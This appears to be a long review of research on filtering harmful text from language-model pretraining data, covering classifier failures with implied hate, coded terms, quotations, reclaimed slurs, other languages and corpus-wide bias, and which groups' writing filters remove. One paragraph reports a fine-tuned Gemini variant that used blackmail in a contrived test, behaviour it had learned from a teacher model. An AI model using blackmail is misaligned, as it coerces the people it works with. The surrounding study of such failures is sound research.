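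### Behaviour and knowledge

Post-training often hides an ability without removing it. Li and colleagues accept this and conclude that a developer might as well teach the model about toxicity properly. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same weakness to argue for erasing the internal patterns that produce toxic text. The disagreement matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off the steering or train away the safety tuning, leaving the more toxic model in the first row of the table.

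*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) replied directly to the claim that bad data can be useful. The researchers had found that filtering out text related to biological weapons gave a model lasting protection, which seemed to contradict the 4chan results. They also had to explain why the filtered models in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones after safety training.

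They suggested that the difference lies in what the developer wants to suppress. Insulting people and going along with harmful requests are tendencies that require no precise knowledge. A laboratory method consists of exact facts that appear in few documents, so a model that never reads those documents may be unable to work it out. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. If it is right, the argument for keeping harmful text is much stronger for abusive text than for dual-use text.

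Developers have options besides keeping or deleting a page, even when it contains abuse. *Safety Pretraining* describes rewriting harmful material with added context and tagging what remains unsafe, so that a model can learn about the Holocaust, for example, together with its consequences. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) leaves documents in the corpus but reduces what the model learns from particular harmful tokens. Experiments also support outright removal, which reduced bias in a test in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026).

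Post-training can also introduce unwanted behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. It was confused about the date and used blackmail in a contrived test, largely because it had learned these behaviours from the model that wrote its example answers. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove the behaviour, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. This finding is about post-training data, where replacing bad examples with good ones may sometimes work better than deleting them.

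### Training on the whole crawl

A broader argument against filtering comes from Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They asked which version of a corpus gives the best model if computing power is no object. Their starting pool was a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, and they compared it with five filtered versions:

- an English filter, which kept 28 per cent of the tokens
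- a filter for repetitive text, which kept 45 per cent
- a rule that a page must contain common English words such as "the" and "of", which kept 50 per cent
- a copy of the RefinedWeb pipeline, which kept 13 per cent
- the full DataComp-LM pipeline, which kept 2 per cent.

The researchers trained models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the same text many times. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered pool, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered pool than on all five filtered versions. A filtered corpus contains less to learn, so a large model stops benefiting from it sooner. The unfiltered pool still gave better results when the researchers increased the DataComp-LM version to 100 million tokens, in case its small size had made the comparison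 unfair.

Large models even tolerated deliberately scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, up to eight times the size of the pool. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except at the largest amount, where training stopped before the model caught up with the one trained without them. Scrambled text still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

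To see if the result would hold for the whole web, they repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The larger the pool, the more computing it took for unfiltered text to win. Extending the trend to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens gave a crossover near 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. The standard estimate of training cost is

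operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

One version of the projection assumes that the model trains on the collection four times, in which case 10^30 operations corresponds to about 170 trillion parameters. A second version, with a different assumption about training length, gave a similar total, but both extend a trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments.

Until developers have that much computing power, filtering still helps, as Mohri and colleagues acknowledge. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public corpora from 2019 to 2025. Better corpora cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Some of the gain from better corpora came from wider crawls and better text extraction rather than filtering. Filters can also be too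 strict, even at modest computing budgets. In 2021, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* reported that aggressive quality filtering made a model worse at many tasks.

The result is also weak evidence about harm. The filters mostly target language, repetition and quality, and the main measure is the loss on three collections of fairly clean text, including C4. A model can predict an encyclopedia article very well and still write abuse when prompted. The researchers suggest that a large enough model handles good and bad text in separate components, so the bad doesn't interfere with the good. If so, the model has learned the bad text too and could reproduce it. They did no post-training, so the experiments don't show how easily a developer could stop it from doing so.

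The researchers expect that a model would learn a false claim, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France, if enough pages repeated it. In their analysis, a filter helps only if it removes a larger share of wrong statements than of right ones, and it helps little where right statements already dominate. To see how common wrong statements are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, and the other three subjects they reported were similarly one-sided. But few people have a motive to spread false answers to astronomy questions, so the balance could be much worse for vaccines or elections.

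## Can a filter recognise harm that depends on context?

A filter has to tell harmful text from harmless text that looks like it, and the words alone are often not enough. A reader may also need to know what the writer implies, whether the writer is quoting someone, who the writer is, and what the rest of the page says. Filters also have two problems that reading a page more closely would not solve. Developers often train a filter on one kind of text and use it on another, and some harms are spread across a corpus so that no single page contains them.

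Current language models make far fewer mistakes with quotations and blunt stereotypes in English than the classifiers of 2020 did. They are much less reliable with coded terms, with meanings that depend on the speaker, and with other languages. No filter that evaluates pages one at a time can detect bias in a corpus as a whole, however good its model is.

### Two texts and three filters

In one invented text, a management blog says that women are so naturally caring that it would be unkind to burden them with running a company. In another, a local newspaper reports that a council has suspended a member for calling immigrants "scum", and prints the remark in full, including a swear word. A developer who wants to filter out contempt would remove the blog post and keep the news report.

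| Filter | Blog post | News report |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Keeps it, because it has no listed word | Removes it, because of the swear word |
| Toxicity classifier | Probably keeps it | Probably removes it |
| LLM judge | Probably flags it, if the guidelines cover stereotypes | Probably keeps it |

The classifier errs because it has learnt which individual words appear mostly in friendly comments, such as "naturally" and "caring", and which appear mostly in abuse, such as "scum" and the swear word. An LLM judge can tell from the grammar that the newspaper attributes the insult to someone else. Its training data probably also included the stereotype that women are too gentle to lead, but the judge may still treat the blog post as a compliment unless the guidelines rule that out.

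### Contempt that the writer only implies

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sorts implied hate by the information a reader needs to recognise it. Some comments require only an ordinary understanding of the words, some require outside knowledge, such as knowledge of a historical event, and others require the surrounding situation. In an example from the paper, "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that" could be praise or mockery, depending on the photograph above it. Text extraction discards photographs, so a pretraining filter may lack the necessary information even if its model is excellent.

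*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early test of implied hate, built from the tweets of American hate groups. The researchers removed tweets with openly hateful words and had crowd workers label the rest, which gave them 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets and 13,291 harmless ones. Perspective's F1 was 0.55, while the best model they trained on their own labels, a version of the small language model BERT, reached 0.70. The test was bound to be hard for Perspective because the researchers had removed the kind of hate it detects best.

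They then examined 100 hateful tweets that their best model had missed. In 25, the problem was how the tweet presented a group, as in the headline "three Muslims convicted". Another 19 depended on the link between two harmless statements, such as "I like him and he's white". Coded symbols and irony accounted for 15 each.

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) tried to improve classifiers with more training text. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless, and 98 per cent contained no swear words or slurs. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, at first scored a toxic GPT-3 statement higher than a harmless one only 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would get 50. After training on the statements, it did so 96 per cent of the time. On three collections of text written by people, its results were between 47 and 60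 per cent before this training and between 66 and 71 per cent after. The much larger gain on GPT-3's text suggests that HateBERT had partly learnt patterns specific to GPT-3's writing.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test cases, each with a clear right answer. They chose what to test partly by interviewing 21 people whose organisations deal with online hate. The cases are grouped into 29 tests, of which 18 contain hate and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. Perspective's results show which features of the text it relied on.

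| Test | Example | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing | (omitted) | 100% |
| Implied contempt | "I'd rather die than date" a member of a group | 85% |
| Praise for a group | "I love immigrants" | 54% |
| Reclaimed slurs | (omitted) | 28% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 16% |
| Rejecting a hateful idea | "No immigrant deserves to die" | 4% |

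Perspective got 90 per cent of the hateful cases right but only 48 per cent of the harmless ones, an average of 69 per cent. Its good score on implied contempt is weak evidence that it would catch something like the blog post about caring women, because the test examples are much blunter. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and they also left out anything that requires context from outside the text.

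In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the same cases to four language models from Chinese companies (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*). The average score across hateful and harmless cases was between 95 and 97 per cent. The cases may have been in the models' training data, because Röttger and colleagues published them years ago, but the improvement over Perspective is still very large. It does not extend to every language model. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that a Mistral model missed 42 per cent of the cases of implied contempt.

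Wang and Song also compared sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. It does not list immigration status, and Hy4 became worse at recognising hatred of immigrants, with its extra misses for that group rising from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. Developers who write guidelines for a judge therefore need to test them on each group, because an omission can change the labels more than an explicit instruction does.

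### Coded terms

People often disguise words to get past moderation. A TikTok user might write "deew" next to a left-pointing arrow, so that readers reverse the letters and get "weed". In Chinese restaurant reviews, "newspaper eat" can mean "not tasty". Hate groups also use codes, and they can replace a term once moderators learn it, so a fixed word list soon goes out of date.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 800 Chinese reviews and 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The models had to decide whether each text contained a coded expression. One version of the prompt described 11 general methods of disguise, such as substituting similar sounds or using emoji as symbols.

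| Model | English, plain prompt | English, with methods | Chinese, plain prompt | Chinese, with methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

With the plain prompt, two of the models did little better on the Chinese reviews than always answering "no code", which would have been right for 51 per cent of those reviews and 55 per cent of the English posts. Describing the methods helped every model in both languages. This is promising for filters, since a new code may use an old method. *IYKYK* (2025) recounts a 2023 study by Mendelsohn and colleagues of more than 300 "dogwhistles", phrases with a hidden meaning for insiders, including racist, antisemitic and transphobic ones. A model decoded them better when the prompt explained what a dogwhistle is.

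*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) compared several models on coded Chinese reviews, and the model with the highest recall did not have the highest precision, so choosing the best one is not simple.

Detecting coded language perfectly would not be enough to identify harm because, as Firoozfar and colleagues point out, vulnerable people also use it to protect themselves. Someone in the opioid thread might disguise drug names out of habit, because other sites hide posts that name them. A filter would still have to distinguish a person selling the drugs from one trying to quit.

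### Quotations and news reports

Language models have become much better at handling quotations, but the improvement is recent and uneven. HateCheck includes examples that quote hate speech to condemn it. In *A Modular Taxonomy*, Llama 3 wrongly labelled 94 per cent of these as hateful, and the Mistral model 77 per cent. In Wang and Song's tests a year later, MiniMax M3.1 Flash mislabelled 27 of the 173 examples, or 16 per cent. Some of its explanations identified the text as a quotation but still included objections to the quoted words.

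An error rate of 16 per cent could still lead a judge to remove many pages wrongly, because pages that discuss abuse far outnumber abusive ones. Mendu and colleagues labelled 3.5 per cent of FineWeb pages as topical for hate and violence, and only 0.3 per cent as toxic. If a judge misread 16 per cent of the topical pages, it would wrongly remove about 0.55 per cent of the corpus, nearly twice the share that is toxic. The real figure might be lower, because many of the topical pages quote nobody.

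News reports can be harder for a filter to classify than HateCheck's examples. HateCheck's quotations come with an explicit condemnation, such as "deeply hurtful", while a reporter may record what someone said without condemning it. This helps explain why HarmFormer scored so low on hate and violence.

### Meaning that depends on the speaker

A retired man who jokes on his blog that pensioners are hopeless with computers is laughing at himself. If an employer wrote the same sentence in notes on job applicants, it would be a reason not to hire older people. The meaning of a slur can also depend on who uses it, because members of a group sometimes reclaim a word that others use against them.

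Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. The systems' agreement with the majority label, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

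The definitions did not reliably help the systems distinguish reclaimed language from derogatory language. Google's ShieldGemma improved from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64 when its prompt said that reclaimed language was allowed, but Llama 3 and one other model got worse. ShieldGemma also gave lower harm scores to both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so it may have become more likely to miss real abuse.

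All eight systems are now old, and newer models might do better. But the community members labelled each post on the assumption that its writer belonged to the group, and a scraped page often gives no indication of who wrote it. Even a better model cannot recover that information if the page does not contain it.

### One reply in a long thread

In the opioid thread, one of the dozen people might offer to sell pills by private message. The offer might take up only two lines of an otherwise useful page. Classifiers with a short input limit have to split such a page or ignore part of it.

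A page of 1,000 words has about 6,000 characters, or 12 pieces of 500. A developer can average the scores for the pieces, but then one bad reply barely raises the average. If the piece containing the offer scores 0.95 and the other 11 score 0.05 each, the average is only 0.125.

Taking the highest score instead, as Mendu and colleagues did when they tested Perspective, raises the number of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless page of *k* pieces is

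1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If *f* is 1 per cent and there are 12 pieces, that comes to 11 per cent. Cutting up the text can also separate a quotation from the sentence that condemns it, so even a good classifier receives only the abuse.

Longer inputs help somewhat. When Mendu and colleagues doubled their model's input limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens, its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the average document in Marin's corpus is longer than that. Large language models can process the whole thread, which largely solves the problem of missing text. The developer still has to decide what to do with a good page that has one bad reply. Deleting just the reply requires a model that can find it, and finding passages is harder than labelling documents. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 found only 48 per cent of the coded expressions in Firoozfar and colleagues' English posts.

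### From comments to web pages

Many classifiers were trained on short comments, in which abuse tends to be direct and personal. That training would do little to help them recognise the harm in a long, formal web essay that argues, with footnotes and no insults, that some group is unfit to vote.

Mendu and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing HateBERT on web pages. Without further training, it found only 29 per cent of the toxic pages, with an F1 of 0.39. Training on labelled pages raised its F1 to 0.81. Part of the gain came from learning about other harms, such as fraud, which HateBERT was never designed to detect. In addition, GPT-4o, rather than people, produced all the labels. Even so, this looks like one of the easier failures to reduce, because developers can now have a language model label as many pages as they need.

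Test sets also contain far more hate than ordinary text does. About 69 per cent of HateCheck's cases are hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages, drawn from a full day on Twitter in September 2022 and labelled by trained native speakers. It estimated that only 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful. At that rate, if a model caught 96 per cent of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the others, only about 6.5 per cent of the tweets it flagged would be hateful.

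Results on real tweets were still poor, although ordinary tweets are mostly easier to judge than HateCheck's deliberately difficult cases and might cause fewer false alarms. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. With the best trained classifier for each language, flagging the highest-scoring 3.2 per cent of tweets would catch about half of the hateful ones, with a precision of only about 4.5 per cent.

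Many of the false alarms were tweets that used aggressive language without attacking a protected group. Others quoted hate or had a meaning that depended on context. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are good enough to choose tweets for people to review, but not to remove them automatically. A social media company can hire reviewers for this, but the developer of a pretraining corpus would have hundreds of millions of flagged pages to review.

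### Languages other than English

The models in Tonneau and colleagues' study did especially badly in non-European languages. They also did better in several other European languages than in English, even though developers have more English training data, so the amount of training data cannot be the whole explanation.

Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, looked for inconsistency in how language models label Urdu, which has 246 million speakers and which Perspective does not support. They had five models label Urdu texts as hateful, offensive or normal, translate the texts into English, and label the translations.

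The label differed between the English and Urdu versions for 16 per cent of texts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest rate, and for 32 per cent with a small Qwen model, the highest. Between 2.4 and 9.9 per cent of texts passed as normal in Urdu but not in English. These figures measure inconsistency, not error, because the Urdu label might be the right one. They also depend on the quality of the translation. In a retest of three of the models on 125 texts, the label changed for 12 to 15 per cent with Google Translate and 19 to 25 per cent with a weaker translation program.

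A translated English test can't fully measure how well a filter works in other languages and cultures. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Some harms are also specific to a culture. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a page recommending head massages, which could offend people who consider the head sacred. Guidelines written for American readers would give a filter no basis for flagging it.

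### Bias across a whole corpus

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 pages that each describe one nurse, and 90,000 of them use "she". A page-by-page filter cannot detect this bias, because it evaluates each page separately.

A model trained on these pages learns that "she" is about nine times as likely as "he" in a sentence about a nurse. If it always writes the more likely word, every nurse in its stories will be a woman. The model's output can therefore be more one-sided than its training text.

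To find a skew in the pronouns used for nurses, a program can search for pages about nurses and count the pronouns, or people can read a random sample of those pages. With 1,000 pages, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, so sampling works much better here than it does for rare harms. But someone first has to think of checking nurses. OpenAI's reweighting method for DALL·E 2 did not require anyone to name a group, but it restored the balance of the unfiltered data, so it would not correct a bias already present in that data.

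A developer who finds the pattern can delete pages, change how often the model sees them, or add new ones.

| Action | Pages that say "she" | Pages that say "he" | Share that say "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Remove a random 5% | 85,500 | 9,500 | 90% |
| Delete 80,000 "she" pages | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Count each "he" page nine times | 90,000 | 10,000, counted as 90,000 | 50% |
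| Add 80,000 "he" pages | 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% |

Deletion wastes most of what the corpus says about nursing. Reweighting keeps every page. If *b* is the current share that say "she" and *t* is the target, each "he" page should count

*b*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *b*))

times as much as a "she" page. For an even split, that is nine times. For a target of 80 per cent, it is 2.25 times. The drawback is that the model sees the same 10,000 pages repeatedly, along with everything else they have in common. If most of them come from American hospitals, reweighting makes the corpus more American.

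Adding sources avoids the repetition, but somebody has to find or write the new text. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated new text for training classifiers. They noted that in one existing collection, more than 93 per cent of mentions of Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could learn to treat any mention of the group as a sign of toxicity. To break that link, they had GPT-3 write roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about each group.

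The developer also has to choose a target gender ratio. An even split would misrepresent nursing, where most people are women. Matching the true share would be accurate, but a model that always picks the more likely word would still describe every nurse as a woman.

Sometimes the harmful pattern is within a single website. A site might report every crime by an immigrant and none by anyone else, using only accurate court records. A filter that judges each page separately would have no basis for removing any of the reports. A curator who read 50 of them in a row would probably notice the pattern, and a program that counted which groups each site mentions in its crime reports could help the curator choose which sites to read.

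## Whose writing is removed by mistake?

A filter's mistakes affect some people more than others. If a classifier has learned that the word "gay" usually appears in insults, it may remove a report about same-sex marriage. A filter that uses a list of swear words will remove more pages from people who swear casually. Researchers have measured these losses both in writing by members of a group and in writing about them.

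The strongest evidence of mistaken removal is for the C4 word list, which removed text about gay people and text in African American English far more often than other text. Quality filters have different biases and remove much more text. The effect of these removals on current models is less clear, because the main experiments date from 2021.

### What the C4 word list removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with the version made without the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6 per cent, but 21 per cent of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. The list is therefore especially likely to remove long discussions like the opioid thread.

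The researchers took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and sorted them into 50 groups by similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the other 69 per cent may still have been hateful, because vocabulary shows what a page is about but not whether it is harmful.

They then searched for 22 sets of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal:

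association = log( *P*(mention and removal) / (*P*(mention) × *P*(removal)) )

The result is zero if the list removes pages with the word at the ordinary rate, and positive if it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had the strongest association with removal. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages. Most were the kind that the list is supposed to catch, but 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

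Dodge and colleagues classified pages by dialect using a statistical model built from American census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. The list removed 42 per cent of the pages labelled as African American English and 32 per cent of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those labelled as white-aligned English.

The dialect labels are unreliable, however. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 texts that the same model had assigned to that dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42 per cent figure may therefore partly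 reflect the list's effect on pages about hip hop.

A second measurement avoids some of this problem. Deas and colleagues ran a program that looks for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is", as in "he running". All 17 were rarer in the version of C4 filtered with the word list than in the version without that filter.

They also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 scored African American English lower than white mainstream English. But the researchers used the same dialect model to choose the test pages, taking those it gave a probability of 0.8 or more. The native speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the model's labels in that range, so the result is better evidence about web pages that resemble the dialect than about the dialect itself.

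### Whose prose scores well

Quality filters remove more text than harm filters, so even a slight bias in a quality filter can exclude many writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The writers were all students and often covered the same topics, so differences in scores between schools could reveal a bias toward certain places.

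The researchers matched 968 of the schools to public data about their areas. Other things being equal, the average article from a wholly urban county would score about 7 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than one from a wholly rural county. Scores also rose by 1 point when the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, and by 1 point when house prices doubled. Articles from a city school would therefore score about 11 points higher than those from a rural school if the city's houses cost four times as much and its share of adults with degrees were 40 percentage points higher.

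Under GPT-3's sampling rule, this gap nearly doubles a page's chance of entering the corpus, from 0.65 per cent at a score of 0.25 to 1.17 per cent at 0.36.

Still, the measures of place and school together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, and subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, which would affect almost everyone in the opioid thread.

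The scores also had little to do with other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. For essays from an English test for foreign students, the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. A developer therefore can't defend the losses by saying that the classifier picks out accurate or well-written text.

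Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of writers in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owners. They used programs to extract the owners' interests, occupations and countries, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. For most filters, they looked at whose pages would be lost if a developer removed the lowest-scoring tenth. A filter that treated every group alike would remove about 10 per cent of each group's pages.

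A classifier modelled on GPT-3's removed 33 per cent of pages by home inspectors and 23 per cent of pages by estate agents. When the researchers instead kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, they kept 37 per cent of those by game developers. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations generally scored higher, but the relationship was weak.

The researchers expected companies, which can afford editors, to do better than individuals, but nearly every filter gave individuals higher scores. A set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'.

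Location mattered most for the language filters. One of them, CLD2, removed English pages from East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because 29 per cent of the East Asian sites were in a group about industrial products, whose pages tend to score badly. But Asian pages still got the lowest language scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject. Some pages mixed English with another language, and the filters also mistook the names of people, places and products for foreign text.

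None of the ten was a harm filter. The researchers also left out race and gender, because people seldom state them on such pages.

### Seven filters and the people they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey includes an experiment on both harm and quality filters, in which they counted the people a text mentions instead of those who wrote it. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages from Common Crawl. A program found people's names and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions, and only 21 per cent were of women.

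The table shows the share of each group's mentions that seven filters removed. The "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
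| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality, compared with pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

For each of the five harm filters, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The relative differences between groups can be large, but these filters removed few mentions overall. The C4 list would lower women's share of all mentions from 21.5 to 21.2 per cent. The Reddit-based quality filter would raise it to 24.7 per cent, because it removed more mentions of men. In this test, women's under-representation came far more from the original crawl than from any filter.

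Some of the removals were probably intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor. Others look like plain mistakes. The phrases "married to" and "of white" were among the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, which is supposed to contain slurs.

The quality filters were also poor at removing harm. The Reddit-based one kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69 per cent of those that a harm filter had flagged. It would therefore remove nearly half of the text and raise the proportion of flagged sentences in the rest.

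These counts cover only people with Wikidata entries, many of them actors and politicians. They don't measure what happens to text about private people, or to sentences that refer to "a trans woman" without naming her.

### The June 2026 audit

A later study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), includes such references. The researchers searched about 103,000 Common Crawl pages for names and for words that describe gender or origin. They ran four filters on the sentences they found: the C4 word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT. They also ran three guardrail models, which developers use to screen a chatbot's prompts and answers: Llama Guard 3 from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and MD-Judge from academic research.

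The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, by whom the sentence mentions.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
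| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues conclude that filters and guardrails both flag mentions of marginalised groups too often. For transgender people, the table supports this for all three guardrails but only one of the four filters, the C4 list, which some developers still used in 2025. The Hatebase list flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people, and the two trained classifiers flagged both at almost the same rate.

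In the seven-filter experiment, the same word list removed only 2 to 4 per cent of mentions. These figures are higher because the researchers calculated the group rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The 76.8 per cent therefore does not mean that the list would remove three quarters of all sentences about transgender people.

Selecting sentences this way could reverse a comparison. Suppose the filters flag 10 per cent of all sentences about transgender people and 20 per cent of those about cisgender people. If the word list flags 76.8 per cent of the first set and 48.5 per cent of the second, it flags 7.7 per cent of all sentences about transgender people and 9.7 per cent of those about cisgender people. The audit does not give the overall rates needed to check whether this happened. The published numbers also don't quite fit the description of the set.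 Every sentence in it should have been flagged by at least one of the four filters, but their rates for cisgender people add up to only 77 per cent.

The selection may have widened the gaps for the guardrails too. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with the C4 list much more than with the other filters, probably because all three respond to sexual content. If sentences about transgender people were selected mainly because they contained sexual words, the guardrails would flag more of those sentences even when treating both groups alike.

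The most extreme result was for sentences that mention Central America. The C4 list flagged 99.3 per cent of them and Llama Guard 95.9 per cent, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1 per cent. The audit does not explain this. The two high rates might come from large numbers of similar adult adverts, in which case they would be weak evidence of how the systems treat ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama.

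### What the filters missed, and what people would keep

The audit also covered 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. MD-Judge put 2,948 of them, or 1.1 per cent, in its category for toxic or demeaning text, which three of the four filters are also supposed to catch. This suggests that a filter can remove harmless text about a group while keeping text that shows contempt for the same group. But these classifications come from one model, and nobody checked them all by hand.

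Two linguistics students interning with the research team checked 500 sentences from the audit. They decided whether they would remove each one and could describe the harm of keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3 per cent of those a guardrail had flagged.

The annotators' reasons for keeping text included practical information (76 mentions), political viewpoints (54) and first-person testimony (16). Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and one annotator worried that removing it would deprive people with warts of health information. The opioid thread contains both practical information and testimony, so these annotators might well have kept it. By contrast, all four filters passed an advert for cannabis sweets, which the researchers give as an example of text that annotators would remove.

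The 88.5 per cent is not a general error rate for filters, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences that filters and guardrails classified differently. People's judgments would probably match the systems' results more often on obvious pornography or abuse. Unlike a filter, the annotators also weighed the downsides of keeping a sentence against those of removing it, so they could consider a sentence harmful and still keep it.

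The two annotators' decisions were also not always consistent. They agreed 85 per cent of the time, which gives an agreement score of 0.46 after correction for chance. In the audit's examples, one advert for sex work should be removed because it is demeaning, while another should stay because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it.

### What happens to the model

The newer audits count what filters remove but don't train models on the remaining text. The best evidence of how filtering affects a model comes from two experiments in 2021.

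Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower perplexity means better predictions. To compare dialects, they used pairs of harmless tweets that said the same thing in African American English and in white-aligned English.

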